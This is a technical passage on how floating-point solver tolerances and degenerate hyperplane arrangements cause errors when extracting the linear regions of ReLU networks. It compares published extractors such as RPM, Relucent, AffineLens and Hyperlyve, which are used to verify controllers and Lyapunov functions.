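The network run in single precision matches the real-valued function at every single-precision input in the square, so any error in the partition comes from the extraction alone. The outputs match because single precision stores both biases exactly and the subtractions are exact wherever a neuron is active. For example, both return 0.0625 at x₁ = 0.5 + 2⁻²⁴, the only single-precision number strictly inside the slab.

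The fourth activation pattern, with the first neuron inactive and the second active, requires x₁ ≤ 0.5 and x₁ ≥ 0.5 + 2⁻²³, so its region is empty. The optimum of its radius program is −6.0 × 10⁻⁸, which a solver that tolerates errors of 10⁻⁷ or more cannot reliably distinguish from the slab's +6.0 × 10⁻⁸. A closed feasibility test may accept both patterns, since the point x₁ = 0.5 + 2⁻²⁴ violates the two contradictory inequalities by only 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ each. A radius threshold of 10⁻⁶ rejects both. Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁹ and the threshold to 10⁻⁸ would separate them, but these settings would fail for a slab a hundred times thinner.

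Row scaling changes the test's result here too. For any c > 0, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so moving the factor 2²⁰ from the output weights to the first layer does not alter the function. The slab's two rows become 2²⁰ times longer, and the largest common margin rises from 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.0625, far above typical solver tolerances. The radius stays at 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ because the slab's width has not changed.

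### Extra regions and missing regions

Accepting the empty pattern adds an entry to the list that no input can use. Later layers may split it again, so the list or tree can grow considerably. A verifier with its own tolerances may also report a violation inside the non-existent region, which the engineer can check by running the network at the reported input. The extracted controller is larger and takes longer to produce and check, but it still covers all of the network's behaviour.

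Rejecting the slab loses some of the network's behaviour, and how much depends on how the extraction searches for regions. Suppose a splitting method has cut the square at x₁ = 0.5 and then treats the right-hand part as undivided by the second neuron. If it takes the neurons' signs from a point well inside that part, it assigns the constant output 0.125 to everything right of 0.5. Every input still has an affine function, but the slab's is wrong, with an error of up to 0.125 at its left edge.

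A facet march that starts on the left loses much more. It crosses the facet x₁ = 0.5, computes a radius below the threshold, and discards the slab. The other three sides of the starting region are edges of the square, so the march ends without reaching the region beyond the slab, which makes up a quarter of the square. A march that started on the right would miss the other three quarters.

*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) proves that, for networks in general position, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average in d dimensions. In its experiments, the average approached that bound as the networks grew. Most regions can therefore be entered from several neighbours, so a march might find a way around a single thin region. However, thin regions tend to occur in rows. If further neurons cut the slab into a hundred pieces, no piece can contain a ball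 wider than the slab, so a threshold of 10⁻⁶ rejects all hundred and the march cannot cross the slab.

A complete barrier of this kind requires two neuron boundaries that stay within twice the threshold of each other across the whole area being searched. If they diverge somewhere, the march passes through the wider part. Robinson and colleagues saw nearly parallel boundaries in their pendulum network and suggested a training penalty that makes similar neurons in a layer converge, after which one could merge them. Using the penalty without merging the neurons would produce the geometry that blocks a march.

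The simplest protection is to decide separately whether to list a region and whether to search beyond it, two decisions that programs usually combine. A program can then leave a thin region out of its list and still cross it by flipping the neurons that define its far side and testing the resulting activation patterns. The search continues, and only the thin region itself needs repair.

### Facets lost as redundant

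A march can also fail before it tests any neighbouring pattern, because it crosses only the facets that remain after redundant inequalities are removed. In the redundancy test, if row i has length 1, the amount by which the maximum of a_i·x exceeds b_i is how far the region would extend past the boundary without that row.

For the region to the left of the slab, the two relevant rows are x₁ ≤ 0.5 and x₁ ≤ 0.5 + 2⁻²³. Without the first row, the region would extend by 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. A program that treats extensions below 10⁻⁶ as zero therefore classes the first row as redundant, although it defines a facet. The second row is redundant as long as the first is present. If the program tests each row against all the others and then deletes every row it classed as redundant, it removes both. The left-hand region then covers the entire square and assigns it output 0. This error is worse than a gap between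 regions, because a check that every input belongs to some region would succeed even though a quarter of the square had the wrong output.

Vincent and Schwager delete rows one at a time, which prevents the loss of both. Once the first row is gone, the second is no longer redundant, so it stays and the region ends 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ too far to the right. Crossing that boundary flips only the second neuron, which leads to the empty fourth pattern instead of the slab. A program that treated rows this close as duplicates would flip both neurons together and reach the right-hand region, losing only the slab.

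Even a test with no margin can drop a facet, because solvers also have an optimality tolerance, which is 10⁻⁶ by default in Gurobi and 10⁻⁷ in HiGHS and GLPK. A solver can stop before reaching the maximum if the objective is improving at a rate below this tolerance. For example, take the rows x₂ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁸ x₁ in the same square. The first row defines a facet of length 1, from (0,0) to (1,0). To test it, the linear program maximises x₂ subject to the second row. The true maximum is 5 × 10⁻⁸, at x₁ = 1. At x₁ = −1 the value is −5 × 10⁻⁸, and it rises by only 5 × 10⁻⁸ per unit increase in x₁. A solver may therefore accept the corner at x₁ = −1 as optimal, and because the value there is below zero, the test deletes the facet.

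### Bounding the error from a dropped region

If the extraction drops a region but keeps its neighbours, their affine laws can cover the region with a calculable error. Let the dropped region have radius r and affine law g·x + c, with gradient g. Take any point x in the region and let ρ be the distance from x to the nearest facet. The ball of radius ρ around x fits inside the region, so ρ ≤ r.

Let g′ be the gradient of the law across that facet. The network is continuous, so the two laws agree on the facet, and two affine functions that agree on a facet agree on the whole hyperplane containing it. Let y be the point of this hyperplane closest to x. The laws take the same value at y, and their difference at x is therefore

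(g − g′)·(x − y), which is at most ρ‖g − g′‖ ≤ r‖g − g′‖ in absolute value.

The slab has gradient 2²⁰ in the direction of x₁, and its neighbours on both sides have gradient zero. The bound is 2⁻²⁴ × 2²⁰ = 0.0625. The repaired function is 0 in the left half of the slab and 0.125 in the right half, and its error reaches 0.0625 at the middle. Giving the whole slab to one neighbour would double the largest error.

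Facets on the edge of the input box do not help, nor do facets whose neighbour the extraction program has also dropped. The radius program can exclude both kinds by omitting the term r‖a_i‖ from their rows, which leaves a_i·x ≤ b_i. The optimal r is then the greatest distance from any point of the region to its nearest usable facet, and the bound holds with this value. When many dropped slabs lie side by side, those inside the stack have no usable facet. The error can then build up over the thickness of the whole stack, so the extraction program should keep some of the slabs.

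The bound also shows when a threshold is harmless. In a network with one hidden layer and one output, crossing the boundary of a neuron with incoming weights w and output weight v changes the gradient by v·w, which has norm |v|‖w‖. For a controller with 50 hidden neurons, each with incoming weights of norm at most 3 and an output weight of magnitude at most 10, this norm is at most 30. A dropped region of radius 10⁻⁶ then causes an error of at most 3 × 10⁻⁵. That is smaller than the single-precision error bound of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for a controller of this size, and a closed-loop proof can include both errors as disturbances. For the slab, the same threshold would permit errors of about 1.

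One can instead derive the threshold from the error that the proof can absorb. If the action may be wrong by at most 0.001 and the largest gradient change is 30, regions of radius up to about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ can be discarded. With a gradient change of 2²⁰, the limit is 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is below Gurobi's tightest tolerance, so one can no longer use a solver's radius to decide whether a region is small enough to discard. A safe bound also needs an upper limit on the true r, but a solver that stops early reports too small a value.

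For a controller that picks the action with the largest output, the bound applies to each output separately and does not guarantee the correct action near a tie. A thin region where a different action has the largest output should therefore stay in the list.

### Thresholds in published extractors

The published algorithms handle thin regions in quite different ways, and their completeness arguments mostly assume exact answers from the solver.

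Robinson and colleagues' pseudocode defines the two children of a split with strict inequalities, but the linear program that tests whether to split uses the closed versions, so a hyperplane that only touches a region at a corner counts as crossing it. In the three-neuron network with the third bias changed to 0, the line x + y = 0 meets the first quadrant only at the origin, and the test would split off a child consisting of that point. The algorithm then needs an interior point of each child to read off the signs, and a one-point set has none. The paper sets no threshold, so what happens to thin or flat children depends on the tolerances of MPT, the MATLAB polyhedra toolbox that the implementation uses, and of MATLAB's own solver, linprog.

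RPM, Vincent and Schwager's marching algorithm, relies on the redundancy test alone and does not separately test whether a region exists. If the test wrongly keeps a facet, RPM produces a region that does not exist, and if it wrongly deletes one, RPM can miss every region beyond it. Vincent and Schwager argue that RPM finds every polyhedron because all of them are connected through neighbours. This argument holds when every redundancy test gives the right answer.

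*Hyperlyve* cites a paper by Gaines and Bi for the extraction program Relucent. They modify the redundancy test by loosening the tested row by 1 instead of removing it, then checking whether the optimum violates the original row. The objective can then exceed b_i by at most 1, so the linear program stays bounded even when the region is not. They say they loosen the row for numerical precision, but this does not help with the slab, where the test still has to detect an excess of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Their text requires the optimum to be strictly greater than b_i, while their pseudocode also accepts equality. The two versions agree in general position, but where a hyperplane only touches a region, the pseudocode counts the point of contact as a facet.

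*AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) combines the tests to extract regions layer by layer from networks that may include convolutions, pooling and residual connections. For each region of the previous layer, called the parent, it uses a feasibility program to find the neurons whose hyperplanes meet that region. It then searches from one point in the parent, crossing facets until it finds no new region. The pseudocode computes a Chebyshev centre for each region and describes the centre as interior "if feasible with ε > 0", but does not give a value for ε.

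Wei and colleagues prove that the full-dimensional pieces of a parent form a connected graph, so a search across facets reaches them all. The proof concerns exact pieces and does not account for the solver rejecting one. They also argue that every region returned is non-empty because it passed a feasibility check, but with the default tolerances, the slab's empty counterpart could pass that check. The program recognises regions it has already visited by comparing reduced lists of inequalities, whereas RPM compares activation patterns. If rounding makes a row redundant on one visit and essential on the next, the program can record the same region twice.

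*Hyperlyve* has the most explicit threshold. After crossing a facet, its Algorithm 1 solves the radius program and skips the new pattern if r ≤ ε. This check is useful in practice because the next step passes the inequalities and the centre of the ball to Qhull, a convex-hull program that represents each facet as a point whose distance from the origin is the reciprocal of the facet's distance from the centre. For the slab, two of these points would lie about 1.7 × 10⁷ from the origin and the others at distances of about 1, which would make the convex hull hard to compute accurately.

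The paper gives no value for ε, although it states another tolerance, the 10⁻⁶ half-width of the box around the equilibrium where it does not check that the Lyapunov function decreases. The completeness proof for Algorithm 1 does not include ε. According to the proof, a missing region cannot border any region already found, since the algorithm would have crossed the shared facet, and a region isolated in this way cannot exist. With a positive ε, the algorithm may cross the facet and still discard the region. The proof therefore covers ε = 0 with exact arithmetic, or networks in which every region has a radius greater than ε.

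*Hyperlyve* partially avoids the barrier problem by seeding the first layer with several Sobol points, which are designed to cover a box evenly. At least one of the first eight points lies well to the right of the slab, so a search from these seeds would find both large regions and miss only the slab. The paper describes this seeding only for the first layer. In deeper layers, the search within each parent region starts from a single seed, as it does in *AffineLens*. A thin strip can then cut off part of the parent by crossing only the parent, rather than the whole input space. A march over the complete network, such as RPM, could still leave the parent and come back on the other side of the strip.

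For *Hyperlyve*, a skipped region matters mainly because of its gradient. The network it partitions is a candidate Lyapunov function, which must be positive away from the equilibrium and decrease along every trajectory. The positivity test evaluates the function at the corners of each region. A skipped region shares its corners with its neighbours, so this test still covers it if the search has kept them. The decrease test uses the gradient inside each region, which cannot be inferred from the neighbours' gradients. If the slab were part of a candidate function and the system's state moved through it from left to right, the function would rise by 0.125 in a place that no test had examined. The repair bound does not help, because it limits the error in the output, not in the gradient.

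| Extractor | Deciding test | Threshold in the pseudocode | What one rejected thin region can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson and colleagues | Closed feasibility | None | Only the region itself |
| RPM (Vincent and Schwager) | Redundancy of each row | None | Everything reachable only through it |
| Relucent (Gaines and Bi) | Redundancy, with the tested row loosened by 1 | None | Everything reachable only through it |
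| AffineLens (Wei and colleagues) | Closed feasibility, then Chebyshev centre | ε > 0, no value | The part of the parent region behind it |
| *Hyperlyve* | Chebyshev radius | r ≤ ε, no value | The part of the parent region behind it, unless another seed lies there |

The pseudocode for these algorithms gives no numerical threshold, so an engineer has to find the effective one in the source code and solver settings of the version in use. It also helps to leave r unrestricted in sign and log every pattern whose computed radius lies between −ε and ε, because those patterns need exact arithmetic or a proof of emptiness.

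## Handling coincident, parallel and concurrent hyperplanes

When hyperplanes coincide, or more than d of them meet at a point, some activation patterns have a radius of exactly zero, which a solver cannot distinguish from the radius of a thin region. Several extraction methods avoid these cases by assuming general position. This assumption holds for almost every choice of weights, but engineers often have good reasons to choose weights that violate it.

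### What the genericity theorems guarantee

Berzins relies on a theorem that Elisenda Grigsby and Kathryn Lindsey published in 2022. According to the theorem, in almost every ReLU network the hyperplanes of each layer are in general position, meaning that any k of them intersect in a set whose dimension is k less than that of the space. The exceptions have measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution avoid them with probability one.

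This result treats each layer separately, in its own input space. In the network's input space, the boundaries of deeper neurons bend, and one could still pass through a corner formed by earlier neurons. Masden (2022), in *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions*, rules this out with a further condition called supertransversality. Each layer maps the cells of its input space (such as regions, edges and vertices) to flat pieces in the next space. If such a piece meets a cell of the partition defined by the later layers, their directions together must span the whole space. A vertex has no directions, so it cannot land on a later neuron's boundary.

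Masden proves that almost every network satisfies this condition. The proof shifts the later layers' partition by an arbitrarily small amount, which separates pieces that touch without properly crossing. Such a shift changes only biases, so the result also holds for fixed weights and almost every choice of biases. When a network meets both conditions, a face of dimension k lies on exactly d − k neuron boundaries, and the vertex-based methods depend on this count. In the plane, for example, every vertex lies on two boundaries and every edge on one.

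Gaines and Bi adopt the same assumptions and add that these prevent pieces of different boundaries from being parallel, but this cannot be true in deeper layers. Where only one first-layer neuron is active, every second-layer pre-activation is a multiple of that neuron's output plus a constant, so all second-layer boundaries there are parallel to the active neuron's boundary, whatever the weights. Parallel boundaries cause no problems when they are far apart, but close ones form thin slabs that a solver can miss.

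Theorems that hold for "almost every" choice of weights may fail for stored weights, because the numbers in a fixed format form a finite set, which has measure zero. Even so, ordinary training in single precision rarely produces an exact coincidence by accident. Degenerate arrangements mostly come from design choices, symmetry and compression.

### Where degenerate weights come from

Zero biases are the simplest cause of concurrent hyperplanes, because they make every first-layer hyperplane pass through the origin. With two inputs and 50 neurons, the lines then cut the plane into at most 100 wedges, whereas 50 lines in general position would cut it into 1,276 pieces.

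Other networks contain neurons that are copies or mirror images of each other. A designer can pass a value through a hidden layer unchanged by using x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which takes two neurons with the same boundary. A controller that should satisfy f(−x) = −f(x) can compute g(x) − g(−x) from a single network g. Each first-layer neuron w·x + b then has a partner −w·x + b with a parallel boundary, and the two boundaries coincide if b = 0.

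Compression can also make neuron boundaries parallel. Pruning sets small weights to zero, and if two neurons each keep only one nonzero weight, on the same input, their boundaries are parallel. Quantisation rounds the weights to a few allowed values. If those values are −1, 0 and 1, the boundary of a neuron with two inputs can have only four directions, so any five such boundaries include a parallel pair.

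Concurrent lines also become common. Three lines a_i x + b_i y + c_i = 0 meet at a point or are all parallel exactly when the determinant of their nine coefficients is zero. With integer coefficients from −7 to 7, the determinant is an integer between −1,372 and 1,372, and a layer of 50 neurons has 19,600 triples of lines. If all these values were equally likely, about seven triples would have determinant zero. Small determinants are more common than large ones, so the actual number should be higher. Quantisation schemes often store biases with more digits than weights, which makes concurrent lines rarer but doesn't change which lines are parallel.

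A Lyapunov function is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. *Hyperlyve* concludes that if the function is piecewise affine, the equilibrium must be a vertex. If the equilibrium lay inside a region or an edge, the function would be affine along some line through it and could not be positive on both sides. A vertex needs only d hyperplanes, so this requirement is compatible with general position. In training, however, *Hyperlyve* fixes every first-layer bias at zero, so all the first-layer hyperplanes pass through the equilibrium. Fixing only d of the biases would keep the network generic, but in the experiments training converged more slowly and less reliably with this approach.

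### Counting the regions of three lines

In a network with pre-activations x, y and x + y − b, setting the bias b to 0 makes the three lines meet at the origin and cut the plane into six wedges. A feasibility test with non-strict inequalities accepts the six corresponding sign patterns, but it also accepts (+,+,−) and (−,−,+), which are satisfied only at the origin, so it accepts all eight patterns.

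For b = 10⁻⁹ the lines enclose a triangle with corners (0,0), (b,0) and (0,b). This triangle is a seventh region, with pattern (+,+,−) and an inscribed circle of radius b/(2 + √2) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the region for (−,−,+) is empty. For b = −10⁻⁹ the seventh region has pattern (−,−,+), and the region for (+,+,−) is empty. A rounding error in the bias can therefore create a region, and the sign of the error determines the region's pattern.

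Thomas Zaslavsky's 1975 formula correctly counts the regions of any hyperplane arrangement, degenerate or not. It assigns a number to each distinct nonempty intersection of the hyperplanes, including the whole space as the intersection of none. The whole space gets 1, and every other intersection gets minus the sum of the numbers assigned to the larger intersections that contain it. The number of regions is the sum of the absolute values of all these numbers.

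For b = 0, the plane has the number 1, each of the three lines has −1, and the origin, where the lines meet, has 2, because 1 − 3 + 2 = 0. The absolute values add up to 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. For any other b, the lines cross at three points. Each point lies on two lines and has the number 1, because 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, so the total is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7.

In the plane, n distinct lines form 1 + n + Σ(m − 1) regions, where the sum runs over the crossing points and m is the number of lines through each point. The same formula gives the number of pieces inside a convex parent region if it includes only the lines that cross the interior and the crossing points strictly inside. A layer-by-layer extraction can use this formula to check its count in every parent, provided that it correctly identifies which crossing points coincide.

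In general position the formula reduces to the binomial sum C(n,0) + … + C(n,d), which depends only on the number of neurons n and the number of inputs d. This makes it easy to test any tool on networks with one hidden layer. With five inputs and 16 hidden neurons, the correct count is 6,885. Gaines and Bi trained several such networks, enumerated their regions, and report an average of 6,884.87 with a spread of 0.35, roughly what would result if one enumeration in eight missed a single region. Exact degeneracy is very unlikely in networks trained from random weights, so solver tolerance is the more plausible cause of the shortfall.

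### How splitting and marching fail at the triple point

When b = 0, a splitting method that uses closed feasibility produces eight leaves, two more than necessary, but every input still has a correct law.

In exact arithmetic, concurrent lines make it harder for a facet march to find facets, but not to cross them. The lines x = 0, y = 0 and x + y = 0 divide the plane into six wedges. The facets of each wedge are rays, and apart from the origin each ray lies on just one line, so crossing it flips one neuron. The line x + y = 0 touches the first quadrant only at the origin, so the redundancy test for that row ends in an exact tie. Gaines and Bi give two versions of the test. The strict version finds the six wedges, each with two neighbours. The version that accepts ties would cross at the origin into (+,+,−) and continue until it had found all eight patterns, each with three neighbours.

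Coincident hyperplanes reverse the advantage, making it safer to accept ties than to use the strict test. Suppose a network has the neurons x and −x. The right half-plane has the pattern (+,−) and the left half-plane has (−,+), so both neurons must flip at the boundary, but the search of Gaines and Bi flips exactly one. With the strict test, the duplicate inequalities make each other redundant, and the search never leaves the right half-plane. If the test accepts ties, the search enters the flat pattern (−,−), which contains only the line x = 0, and from there it reaches the left half-plane. Accepting ties thus adds flat patterns to the list but does not lose regions. In floating point, though, the last digits of the solver's answer may determine whether the test detects a tie.

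*Hyperlyve* flips all neurons whose hyperplanes coincide with the facet. This is correct within one layer, because the layer's effective weights stay the same throughout the parent region, but it can be wrong in a march over the complete network. For example, a second-layer neuron with pre-activation ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x| is active on both sides of the line x = 0, although its affine function on each side vanishes on that line. Flipping it together with the first-layer neurons x and −x would give a flat pattern, which holds only on the line itself. The march therefore has to recompute the activation of each coincident neuron, as Vincent and Schwager's algorithm does.

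### How vertex methods fail at the triple point

Edge subdivision fails earlier. With b = 0 and a box where x is between −2 and 2 and y is between −3 and 3, the origin is a vertex once the method has processed x and y, and the neuron x + y is exactly zero there. In the second quadrant, the line x + y = 0 crosses the rectangle from its left side to the corner at the origin, so only one edge of the rectangle has ends with opposite signs. Berzins's method needs two such edges on every face that a neuron cuts, so it cannot build the new edge and leaves the quadrant in one piece.

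The sign-vector bookkeeping also fails at the triple point. Berzins describes each cell by a sign vector, with a zero for every neuron whose boundary contains the cell. To obtain the edges at a vertex, his method changes one zero at a time to + or −. In general position, a vertex in the plane has two zeros, so the method produces its four edges. The triple point has the vector (0,0,0), from which the method produces six vectors such as (+,0,0). This vector requires x > 0, y = 0 and x + y = 0, which is impossible, and the other five are also contradictory. The triple point does have six edges, but each changes two zeros at once. The positive x-axis, for example, is (+,0,+). Because the counts match, a check on the number of edges would pass even though every edge was wrong. Berzins lists non-generic arrangements among the method's limitations.

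Masden's method computes vertices directly. In the first layer it solves for the intersection of every set of d hyperplanes. In later layers it combines new hyperplanes with old ones inside each region. It records a zero for each hyperplane used to compute a vertex and evaluates the network at that vertex to get the remaining signs. Replacing the zeros with + and − in all possible ways then lists the regions around the vertex.

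Three concurrent lines form three pairs, so this method finds the triple point three times. Each time, the third pre-activation should be zero, and the program reads its sign from the rounding error. Consider the neurons 49x − 1, 49y − 1 and 49x + 49y − 2, whose boundaries meet at (1/49, 1/49). In double precision, 1/49 rounds to a number that gives slightly less than 1 when multiplied by 49, so the third value comes out negative every time:

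| Boundaries intersected | Recorded signs |
|---|---|
| 49x = 1 and 49y = 1 | (0, 0, −) |
| 49x = 1 and 49x + 49y = 2 | (0, −, 0) |
| 49y = 1 and 49x + 49y = 2 | (−, 0, 0) |

No three lines have these vertices. The third pre-activation is the sum of the other two, and moving the third line slightly would always give the first row the opposite sign from the other two rows. The program fills in the zeros and gets seven patterns. Two of them, (+,+,−) and (−,−,+), do not exist as regions. The pattern (+,+,+) is missing, although it covers every input with x and y both greater than 1/49. Seven is also the correct count for three lines in general position, so a check against the binomial count would miss the mistake.

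### When the signs at a computed vertex are reliable

Masden describes the algorithm as numerically stable, and the argument for this is sound away from degenerate points. A program that intersects finished polyhedra has to test whether two computed quantities are equal, and rounding makes that test unreliable. The vertex method doesn't need to test which signs are zero, because they are the signs for the hyperplanes used to compute the vertex. All other signs are strictly positive or negative, so a small error in the vertex does not change them. This holds only if the error in solving the linear equations is small compared with the size of the cells.

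One can state this condition for each sign. Let v be the true vertex, let the computed vertex lie within η of v, and let ε bound the rounding error in evaluating the pre-activation a·x + c. The computed sign is correct if

|a·v + c| > η‖a‖ + ε.

At a triple point, the left-hand side of the condition is zero for the third neuron, so the condition fails at any precision. With b = 10⁻⁹, the third pre-activation at the origin is −10⁻⁹, which double precision easily distinguishes from zero. If the same small triangle were near (1, 1), single-precision errors of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ could make it undetectable.

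The error η also grows when hyperplanes meet at a small angle. When two lines cross at an angle θ, solving for their intersection magnifies relative errors by a factor of about 2/θ. At θ = 10⁻⁶, a vertex at distance 1 from the origin, computed in double precision, can be off by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Masden's experiments used 50 networks per architecture, with weights and biases drawn from a normal distribution. The genericity theorems apply to such networks, so the experiments could not have shown how the method behaves at a triple point. A program can guard against errors by comparing the value behind each non-zero sign with the bound above and reporting the vertices that fail. Some of these vertices will be truly degenerate and others nearly degenerate, and only exact arithmetic can distinguish them.

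### A benchmark on degenerate networks

*Hyperlyve* compares its own enumeration tool with RPM, from Vincent and Schwager, and Relucent, from Gaines and Bi. The networks include controllers, standard verification problems and two of its own Lyapunov functions, one for the Lorenz system (a three-variable model of convection) and one for SIS6 (a model of an epidemic on six connected nodes). Times are in seconds, with a limit of one hour.

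| Network | Inputs | Regions | RPM | Relucent | *Hyperlyve* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index | 1 | 236 | 2.7 | 105.2 | 4.6 |
| TaxiNet | 2 | 280,217 | timeout | timeout | 77.6 |
| Lorenz | 3 | 8,222 | incorrect | 19.8 | 4.8 |
| Stanford Bunny | 3 | 31,168 | 97.2 | 71.5 | 5.2 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 39,835 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 | 8.0 |
| SIS6 | 6 | 284 | incorrect | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 734 | 3.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
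| Rejoin | 8 | 6,370,164 | timeout | timeout | 940.2 |

RPM returned incorrect results on both Lyapunov functions, which *Hyperlyve* attributes to the many hyperplanes that meet at the origin. This comparison comes from the developers of a competing tool. They do not report RPM's region counts or describe the errors, so it is unclear whether RPM missed regions or returned extra ones. Concurrency alone should not make a facet march fail in exact arithmetic, but it produces many ties in the redundancy tests, and deciding a few of them wrongly would be enough to cause incorrect results.

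The table also has no separate region counts for Relucent, which assumes general position, so readers cannot tell whether it found the right partition in the two runs it finished. In a second table, on stability proofs, *Hyperlyve* lists 10,868 regions for the Lorenz function and 256 for SIS6. The layer sizes are the same, and the paper does not explain the difference, which could come from separate training runs.

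The headline claim of a more than 150-fold speed-up matches the comparison with Relucent on ACAS Xu. RPM was 44 times slower than *Hyperlyve* on that network, but slightly faster than *Hyperlyve* on L-Index and LunarLander.

Zaslavsky's formula could settle part of the disagreement about correctness. The Lorenz function has 24 neurons in its first layer, and all their planes pass through the origin. If the planes are otherwise in general position and the origin lies inside the domain, the first layer has 2 × (1 + 23 + 253) = 554 regions, compared with up to 2,325 for planes in general position. A tool that reports any number other than 554 for this layer has made an error.

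### Merging hyperplanes that coincide

The most direct way to handle coincident hyperplanes is to find them and treat them as one. For a first layer with single-precision weights, a program can find them exactly. Two hyperplanes coincide when their coefficient vectors p and q, including the biases, are proportional, that is, when p_i q_j = p_j q_i for every pair of positions i and j. The product of two 24-bit significands has at most 48 bits, so double precision represents it exactly and the comparison involves no rounding.

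In deeper layers, the effective weights have already been rounded, so two hyperplanes that coincide in exact arithmetic may differ in their last digits. A floating-point program therefore has to compare them with a tolerance, which creates three problems. First, equality within a tolerance is not transitive. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, parallel lines at 0, 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ match their neighbours, but the outer two do not match each other, so the grouping may depend on the order of comparison. Second, a small difference in direction matters more far from the origin. Normals that differ by 10⁻⁶ put the lines about 10⁻⁴ apart at a distance of 100. Third, the program may merge two boundaries that have a real slab between them.

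Merging hyperplanes does not handle concurrent ones, because they are distinct. A vertex method would also have to merge vertices, record every hyperplane through each merged vertex, and replace the one-zero-at-a-time rule with a test of which edges exist.

### Symbolic and lexicographic perturbation

A different approach treats the degenerate arrangement as if its hyperplanes had been moved slightly, by an unspecified amount. Herbert Edelsbrunner and Ernst Mücke developed this idea for geometric algorithms in 1990 under the name "simulation of simplicity". They add different powers of a positive quantity ε to the input coordinates and treat ε as smaller than any other positive number in the calculation. If an expression would be exactly zero without ε, it takes the sign of its first non-zero term in ε.

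For the triple point, one can perturb the pre-activations to x + ε, y + ε² and x + y + ε³. The boundaries of the first two neurons then cross at (−ε, −ε²), where the third pre-activation is −ε − ε² + ε³, which is negative because −ε dominates. The remaining pre-activation is positive at the other two crossings, so the vertices are (0,0,−), (0,+,0) and (+,0,0). Unlike the signs read from rounding errors, these belong to a real arrangement of three lines. Replacing each zero with + or − gives the six wedges and (+,+,−), a triangle that shrinks to the origin as ε goes to zero. An exact radius calculation on the original inequalities removes this triangle.

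The method keeps every region where all pre-activations are non-zero throughout the interior, because an infinitesimal change cannot reverse a strict inequality. Pre-activations that are zero throughout a region need separate treatment. The method computes each region's affine function from the original weights, so the network does not change.

Perturbing only the biases is convenient in a deep network because the effective biases within a region are then linear in the perturbations, whereas perturbed weights would multiply each other from layer to layer. Masden's result for fixed weights gives good reason to expect that perturbing the biases is enough to remove concurrency. Coincident hyperplanes become parallel, an infinitesimal distance apart, and the final radius calculation also removes the slabs between them.

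The main drawback is that the program has to recognise an exact zero before it uses the terms in ε. In the example with 49, floating point returns about −2 × 10⁻¹⁶ instead of zero, so the program would never apply the rule. Symbolic perturbation therefore needs exact arithmetic, at least for the signs that a floating-point error bound cannot determine.

Control engineers met the same difficulty in multiparametric linear programming, which solves a linear program for all values of some parameters at once. In predictive control, for example, the parameters are the system's current state, and the solution is a control law that is affine on each of many polyhedra. At a degenerate optimum, several sets of constraints describe the same solution, so a search that moves from region to region can produce overlapping regions. In 2007, Colin Jones, Eric Kerrigan and Jan Maciejowski published a lexicographic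 rule for this problem, which attaches a separate infinitesimal to each constraint and compares the resulting vectors entry by entry, as a dictionary orders words.

In a ReLU extraction, a rule of this kind would break the ties in the redundancy tests. If each neuron keeps the same infinitesimal throughout the search, the tests on the two sides of a facet also give the same answer about whether the facet exists. The rule fits into the simplex method, so it needs less new code than a general symbolic scheme. It still produces infinitesimal regions that must be deleted and depends on detecting ties correctly.

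### Random perturbation and what it changes

It is much easier to add a small random number to every bias and run an ordinary extraction. With probability close to one this removes exact concurrency, but the partition then belongs to a different network. Suppose each hidden bias changes by at most δ, and let e bound the resulting change in one layer's outputs. Because the ReLU does not increase differences, the next layer's outputs change by at most

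e_next = |W|e + δ,

starting from e = δ after the first layer. If the weights change as well, by amounts of at most the entries of a matrix Δ, the right-hand side gains the term Δ(H + e), where H bounds the layer's original outputs.

The output of the three-neuron network changes by at most 3δ. For a controller with one hidden layer whose absolute output weights add up to 10, the limit is 10δ. A second hidden layer with weights of the same size raises the limit to 110δ. With δ = 10⁻⁶ and one hidden layer, the change is at most 10⁻⁵, which is less than a tenth of the single-precision error bound of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for a controller of that size. A closed-loop proof can allow for this change in the same way.

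But a perturbation this small does not help the solver. At the triple point it creates a triangle with a radius of at most 8.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is below Gurobi's default tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Setting δ = 10⁻⁴ usually makes the triangle large enough to detect, but uniformly distributed shifts still leave it too small about once in 40 attempts, and the bound on the output change grows a hundredfold. The problem is worse in layers with more neurons. Fifty lines through one point form 100 wedges, and perturbing them into general position adds 1,176 spurious bounded regions.

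Randomly perturbing a Lyapunov function also destroys the property that the proof is meant to establish. The equilibrium is almost certainly no longer a vertex, so the perturbed function cannot be zero there and positive everywhere else. An engineer who perturbs an ordinary controller can deploy the perturbed weights after retesting its performance, which avoids the correction to the proof. The partition then describes the deployed network's real-valued function, so only the rounding error remains to be bounded.

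## Treating lower-dimensional regions and boundary points

Symbolic perturbation creates regions that shrink to a point or a line, and the last step of the extraction deletes them. This is usually safe because the network is continuous. The exceptions depend on what a program counts as a region and how it assigns boundary inputs to regions.

### Six definitions of a linear region

In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six definitions of a linear region in the literature and compare them on a small network with no biases. Its first hidden layer computes ReLU(x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y). The second has pre-activations ReLU(y) − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−y), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y), and the output layer sums its three outputs with weights 1, −1 and 1. The network's output is 0 in the second quadrant, −x where y ≥ x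 ≥ 0, and −y everywhere else.

| Definition | Count | In this network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region: all inputs with one activation pattern | 7 | five full-dimensional pieces and two halves of the x-axis |
| Proper activation region: the same, with full dimension | 5 | four quadrants, the first cut along x = y |
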